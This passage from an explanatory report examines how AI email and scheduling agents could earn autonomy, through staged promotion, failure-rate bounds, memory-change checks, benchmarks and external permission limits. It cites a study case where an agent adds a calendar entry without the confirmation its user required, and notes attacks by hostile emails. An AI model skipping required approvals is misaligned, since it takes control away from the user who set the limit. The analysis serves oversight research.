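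Such records can help either side. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, points out that information about AI systems can make it easier to bring a case but can also help developers and deployers defend themselves. If the log shows that the assistant reported the acceptance on Tuesday morning and the owner ignored the message for six days, the bakery's case is weaker. The records also have to be kept long enough to be used in a lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would let people sue up to six years after discovering an injury, but a developer that deletes logs after 30 days would no longer have them by then.

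The supplier can't see these records when it decides whether to print the boxes. It has to rely on the email, so it helps to know that an agent wrote it. But disclosure alone wouldn't free the bakery from the agreement, because a person can knowingly form a contract with a program. The email should also state what the agent may do, for example: "I'm an automated assistant. I can confirm deliveries, but only the owner can accept new prices or terms." If the assistant then accepted a year's commitment, the supplier would have good reason to check. A separate address for the agent makes such a notice harder to miss.

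The EU's AI Act has a separate disclosure rule that also applies to systems that are not high-risk. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Under this rule, the supplier would learn that it was dealing with a machine, but not how much authority the machine had.

Some users avoid the problem by not letting the agent write to anyone. Siegler lets Muse, dots and Duet sort his inbox but rejects every reply they draft. He wants to know "what I'm signing up for, perhaps quite literally".

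Public information about the products is uneven. The MIT AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry describes an OpenAI product released in July 2025, more than a year before dots. OpenAI discloses that users must approve certain steps, such as buying the items in a shopping cart, and that they can stop the agent at any time and see a record of its actions. But if the agent asks for feedback and gets no answer, it can sometimes continue by itself. The only outside safety testing in the entry concerns biological risks, and the researchers were unsure which existing standards the product met.

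The agent adds a cryptographic signature to every web request, so a website can verify that the request came from ChatGPT. But a site that checks only the ordinary label browsers send may mistake the agent for a human visitor, because that label can look like Google Chrome's. The signature also doesn't show what the user has authorised, and it would not have helped the bakery's supplier because it isn't attached to emails.

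## How could an agent earn more freedom to act alone?

If Siegler's agents sorted his email well for six months, he would know that they can sort email, but not that they can answer it safely. Evidence about an agent applies only to the kind of action, the setting and the model version it came from. Before giving an agent more freedom, a user needs evidence about each new kind of action, and has to collect it without risking serious harm.

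How much freedom an agent should have depends on its setting, even if the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under ordinary market conditions. If the market is severely disrupted, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply, so Shajari's system would reduce the agent's authority, for instance by letting it only recommend trades. An email assistant has a similar problem when its user changes jobs, because its good record with the old clients is weak evidence of how it will handle the new ones.

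In this design, a person sets an upper limit on the agent's authority, which rises and falls within that limit as the evidence changes. The software numbers each version of the agent's authority and checks the number again just before an action takes effect. If at nine the user withdraws the assistant's permission to confirm appointments, the software would not send a confirmation written at seven and held until 9:30. Shajari tested the system only with a simulated broker, so the results show that the software follows its rules but don't establish whether those rules would prevent harm in a real inbox.

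### From replaying old email to acting alone

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise people to agents that work alone within audited limits. It holds that an agent should advance because it has proved reliable, not because someone assumes it is ready. The stages could look like this for the hypothetical assistant.

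| Stage | What the assistant does | What lets it advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Handles old emails with its tools switched off | The user accepts nearly all its choices | It cannot go lower |
| Propose | Drafts actions for new events, and the user approves each one | Few corrections from a user who is still reading carefully | Poor results after a change of model or instructions |
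| Reversible actions | Labels emails and moves the user's own calendar entries, under a daily cap | Few errors in sampled reviews, and successful tests of undoing actions | More errors, or one that the user cannot undo |
| Wider authority | Replies to one named contact, then to others | A good record with each new group | Any serious error, or a new kind of event |

Replay is quick because the assistant can work through three months of email, about 18,000 events, without waiting for them to happen. At each event, the software has to hide everything that came later, including the user's replies. Replay can't show how the dentist's office would have answered a message that the assistant never sent. The user's past choices are also an imperfect standard, as Lucca found when people disagreed about which emails needed a reply. The user should therefore review the cases where the assistant's choice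 differed from theirs before counting them as errors.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit rule for moving an agent up a similar ladder, one skill at a time. The user's corrections must be rarer than they were three review periods earlier and below a fixed limit. If an automatic quality score is available, it must be high enough. A person must also approve the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. Demoting faster than promoting makes sense because an unnecessary demotion only gives the user more actions to approve, while a late one can let errors continue overnight.

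Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that made no mistakes from the start, because its correction rate could not fall. Few corrections can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional test cases. If the user approves a planted reply to the wrong dentist, the assistant's clean record is much weaker evidence that it works well. Their pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts per test and had a model grade the answers. It did not test whether the promotion rule identifies agents that are safe to leave alone.

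Each promotion should come with a written boundary, which *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls a delegation envelope. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks about borderline cases, and outside it either passes the matter to someone else or does nothing. For the dentist, the envelope might cover weekday appointments when the calendar is free. The assistant would ask about a clash and pass any question about treatment to someone else.

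### How many clean actions are enough?

Suppose each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

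A month of 600 actions without a failure supports an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. A bound of 0.1% needs 3,000 actions without a failure, which takes 150 days at 20 a day. If one action fails, the assistant needs about 4,740 actions in total, or 237 days, to support the same 0.1% bound.

The more harm an error would do, the lower the bound needs to be. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more freedom, but lets the developer choose the numbers. With the values used earlier, the highest acceptable error rate is 1 divided by the harm of an error. The frequencies in the table are invented.

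| Action | Harm of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a receipt | 2 | 50% | 5 | Less than a day, at 15 a day |
| Confirm an appointment | 100 | 1% | 300 | 300 days, at one a day |
| Pay a bill | 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 575 years, at one a week |

Counting all the assistant's actions together would hide these differences. A month of 600 actions without an error might include only 30 confirmations, which support an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate for confirmations.

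No single user could collect enough evidence to let the assistant pay bills without limits. But if the bank capped each payment so that a wrong one did only 100 units of harm, the assistant would need 300 payments without an error instead of 30,000. That would still take almost six years at one payment a week. A provider with 10,000 users could observe 30,000 payments in three weeks, but that would only measure the average error rate across users. Someone whose suppliers send unusual invoices could have a much higher rate.

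### Why a clean record can mislead

The bound covers how often the assistant makes errors but doesn't cover how serious they are. At an error rate of 0.1%, the assistant would make about seven errors a year. If one action in 10,000 is a disaster, a trial of 3,000 actions has a 74% chance of including none. Restricting the assistant's permissions so that it can't cause the disaster is much better protection than a longer trial.

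The calculation also treats every action as a separate test. If 600 clean actions all came from 30 correspondents who send the same kind of email each time, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials, with a bound of about 10%. In the case of the misdirected invoices, every invoice the assistant forwarded to the accountant before she left the firm added to its clean record, but none of them tested what it would do after she left.

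The kinds of email an assistant handles also change with the seasons. A record from the spring doesn't cover Christmas closures or year-end tax forms, so the user might have the assistant go back to proposing actions when unfamiliar kinds of email start to arrive.

Hostile senders are a harder problem because they choose what the assistant reads. A low error rate on honest email is almost no evidence of how the assistant will handle an email written to deceive it. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite test cannot rule out an attacker who waits until the test is over, though continued monitoring with the power to withdraw permission can limit the harm.

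The count starts again whenever the model changes. If the provider replaces the model every 60 days, the assistant completes only 1,200 actions with each version, so the bound never falls below 0.25%. The old record is still some evidence if the versions are similar, but a newer model can do worse on a particular task, as Claude Fable 5.1 did against Gray Swan's practised attacker. Before switching, the user can replay saved emails through the new version and require approval again wherever its choices differ from the old version's.

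An always-on agent also changes between model updates, because it keeps writing to its own memory. If the count restarted after every note, the agent could never earn any freedom. Shajari proposes recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and rechecking only the evidence that a change affects. For example, saving a new phone number for the dentist would not affect the assistant's authority, but saving a new standing instruction about appointments would trigger a review.

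Finally, a clean record means only that nobody noticed an error. If the user notices only half of all errors, 600 apparently clean actions support an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, rather than 0.5%.

### Was each change to memory legitimate?

An agent can also give a correct answer while there is a problem in what it has stored. Ding and colleagues argue that tests of always-on agents should judge each change to stored state as well as the final answer. Someone with current authority must have permitted the change. The information must stay with the people and tasks it was meant for, and its source must stay attached. If the user deletes something, the deletion must reach every copy and summary. People must also be able to trace an action back to the record that justified it, and undo the damage if the record was bad.

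In Ding and colleagues' example, a user saves a billing detail. The software restarts and records it a second time, a colleague proposes a different value, and the user then asks the agent to delete the detail. The agent passes an ordinary memory test if its final answer is right, but it fails their test if the deleted value remains in a summary or if it saved a value under a permission that had lapsed.

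Suppose the bakery's owner lets a bookkeeper update suppliers' bank details and withdraws that permission when she leaves the job on Friday. On Monday, an email from her old address gives a new account number for the flour supplier, and the assistant saves it. The number happens to be correct, so the assistant answers every later question about the account correctly and the next payment reaches the supplier. But the assistant has accepted a change from someone with no authority to make it, and would probably accept a thief's account number from the same address.

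Checking the change would catch this fault on Monday, whereas checking answers would miss it until money went to the wrong place. A legitimate change can also make a payment fail, for example if the owner personally enters a wrong digit. Checks therefore need to cover both whether the change is legitimate and whether the stored information is true.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a similar case from everyday life. A user tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking. The time is free and the content is right, so the session would pass a test that checks only the outcome.

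The researchers showed histories like this one to 30 people. On a five-point scale, trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. Models used as judges graded more leniently. They gave Claude Opus 5 about 4.7 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.6 for competence, although it matched the user's preferred level of involvement only 52% of the time. A promotion rule that relies on a model's grades could therefore reward an agent for skipping approvals, as long as its work is good.

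Ding and colleagues also built a small test of their criterion, with nine scenarios and 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or noticing that a permission has lapsed. Three systems that stored the text of events fulfilled 7 of the duties. Two that extracted facts from the text fulfilled 3 and 4. A program that stored nothing fulfilled none, but it passed all 41 checks for leaks and other forbidden behaviour, so a single score combining duties and checks would have made it look respectable.

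The researchers wrote a reference program that fulfilled all 15 duties, so the test can be passed. But the other systems had nowhere to record things like the current version of a permission, and the researchers did not try adding a place for them. The low scores may be due more to missing records than to poor decisions by the models, which were also small. Undoing damage remains the largest gap. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey included any way to roll back stored state, and none reported how often recovery succeeded.

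### What simulated weeks leave out

Simulations can test an agent over weeks of events before it uses a real account. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, has 200 tasks with a median length of 29 simulated days. In one, the agent plans a trip to Japan for the user and their parents. The mother's passport expires too soon, the father needs to carry insulin, and a phishing email asks for a fake visa fee. About a fifth of the benchmark's 7,453 events change the simulated world without notifying the agent, so it must check again to discover them.

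The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 32.5 out of 100. It passed 52% of the stage-specific checks in the first third of a task and 38% in the last third. The models passed between 18% and 35% of the checks on whether an agent respected the limits of its authority. These last figures are rough because the researchers used keywords to sort checks into this group.

These scores don't mean an assistant would mishandle two-thirds of its user's email, because many checks require a particular kind of written record and the models often wrote something else. The tasks also contain more traps than an ordinary month. Still, the decline over time is a bad sign for anyone who wants to give an agent more freedom after a good first week.

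Other benchmarks cover different parts of the problem.

| Benchmark | What it simulates | A main finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeLifeBench | Weeks of events across 22 imitation services | Models miss changes that nobody announces | Waking on its own: the agent runs only when the script sends it something |
| Proactivity-Gym, from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* | 7 to 10 days with a simulated user who reacts to the agent | Good work often comes with the wrong level of involvement | Realistic users and limits on resources, both of which it simplifies |
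| PM-Bench | One week in 80 steps | No set-up completed more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day | Sleep: the model is already running at each step |
| HALO | Everyday events with separate decision points | Most rejected responses came too early or went too far | The agent's own earlier behaviour |

HALO starts every decision without the agent's earlier actions, so a bad note from one decision cannot affect the next. This omission matters most for systematic errors. *SCLATE* (2026) addresses a different gap by putting outside events and the agent's background jobs on one simulated clock. In one run, the clock jumped 15.6 hours to a 2 a.m. job that condensed eight saved facts into three. Ding and colleagues want to check this kind of unattended change to memory.

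Agents also have trouble when plans change. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) had agents keep a timetable based on a user's chats. The agents often did too much and struggled with cancelled events. In PM-Bench, no set-up completed more than 47% of the tasks that a later message had changed.

Ding and colleagues reviewed the field in June and found no benchmark that combined real actions, a privacy boundary and recovery from a bad memory. VibeLifeBench now tests actions and privacy together, though only with imitation services. Neither it nor Proactivity-Gym reports whether an agent can find a bad memory and repair what it did because of that memory. A good result is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone, though a poor one is a good reason to keep it at the proposal stage. Liu and Gabriel warn against using PM-Bench scores to justify leaving an agent unsupervised.

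### Better judgement, outside limits or a person's approval?

People who build and study agents disagree about what should justify more freedom. Some think a model should get more authority as its judgement improves. Anthropic's November 2026 guide makes part of this case by saying that newer models are better at deciding when to check in. In February, Anthropic had gone further, arguing that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

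Those employees were programmers who could still step in, so the figures don't show how Claude would do with nobody there. Anthropic doesn't rely on judgement alone, since its guide also includes permissions. The case for wider freedom would be much stronger if current models handled real email unsupervised for months, asking at the right moments and staying within their authority. More results like Opus 5's 52% match with users' preferred level of involvement would weaken that case.

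Others argue that freedom should depend on limits outside the model, however good its judgement is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from what an agent is capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties an agent's permitted autonomy to how much accountability an organisation will accept. It expects most real applications to stay in the lowest three of its five levels, where people give the instructions or supervise the work. Shajari takes a similar position, although Shajari's system lets good evidence widen an agent's authority up to the limit a person has set.

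CapScope is the best evidence for external limits, because it stopped nearly all the attacks that got past the model's judgement. The case for these limits would weaken if most serious harm came from permitted actions, which limits don't prevent, or if users kept removing the limits to get their work done. It would also weaken if a model made so few errors that the limits blocked far more useful work than harm.

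Chase holds that dangerous actions should always wait for a person's approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites researchers who go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. For payments, the statistics support Chase's view, since one user would need centuries of problem-free payments to justify removing the approval step. But that step would give little protection to a user who approved requests as readily as Anthropic's paid testers did.

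A trial could show the same planted payment errors to users and an automated reviewer. If users who received only a few requests a week caught nearly all the errors and the reviewer did not, the trial would support keeping a person in charge of payments. If the reviewer caught far more than the users, also requiring a person's approval would be hard to justify for small payments that the bank could reverse. For large, irreversible payments, the reviewer would still have to meet the limit of one error in 10,000.
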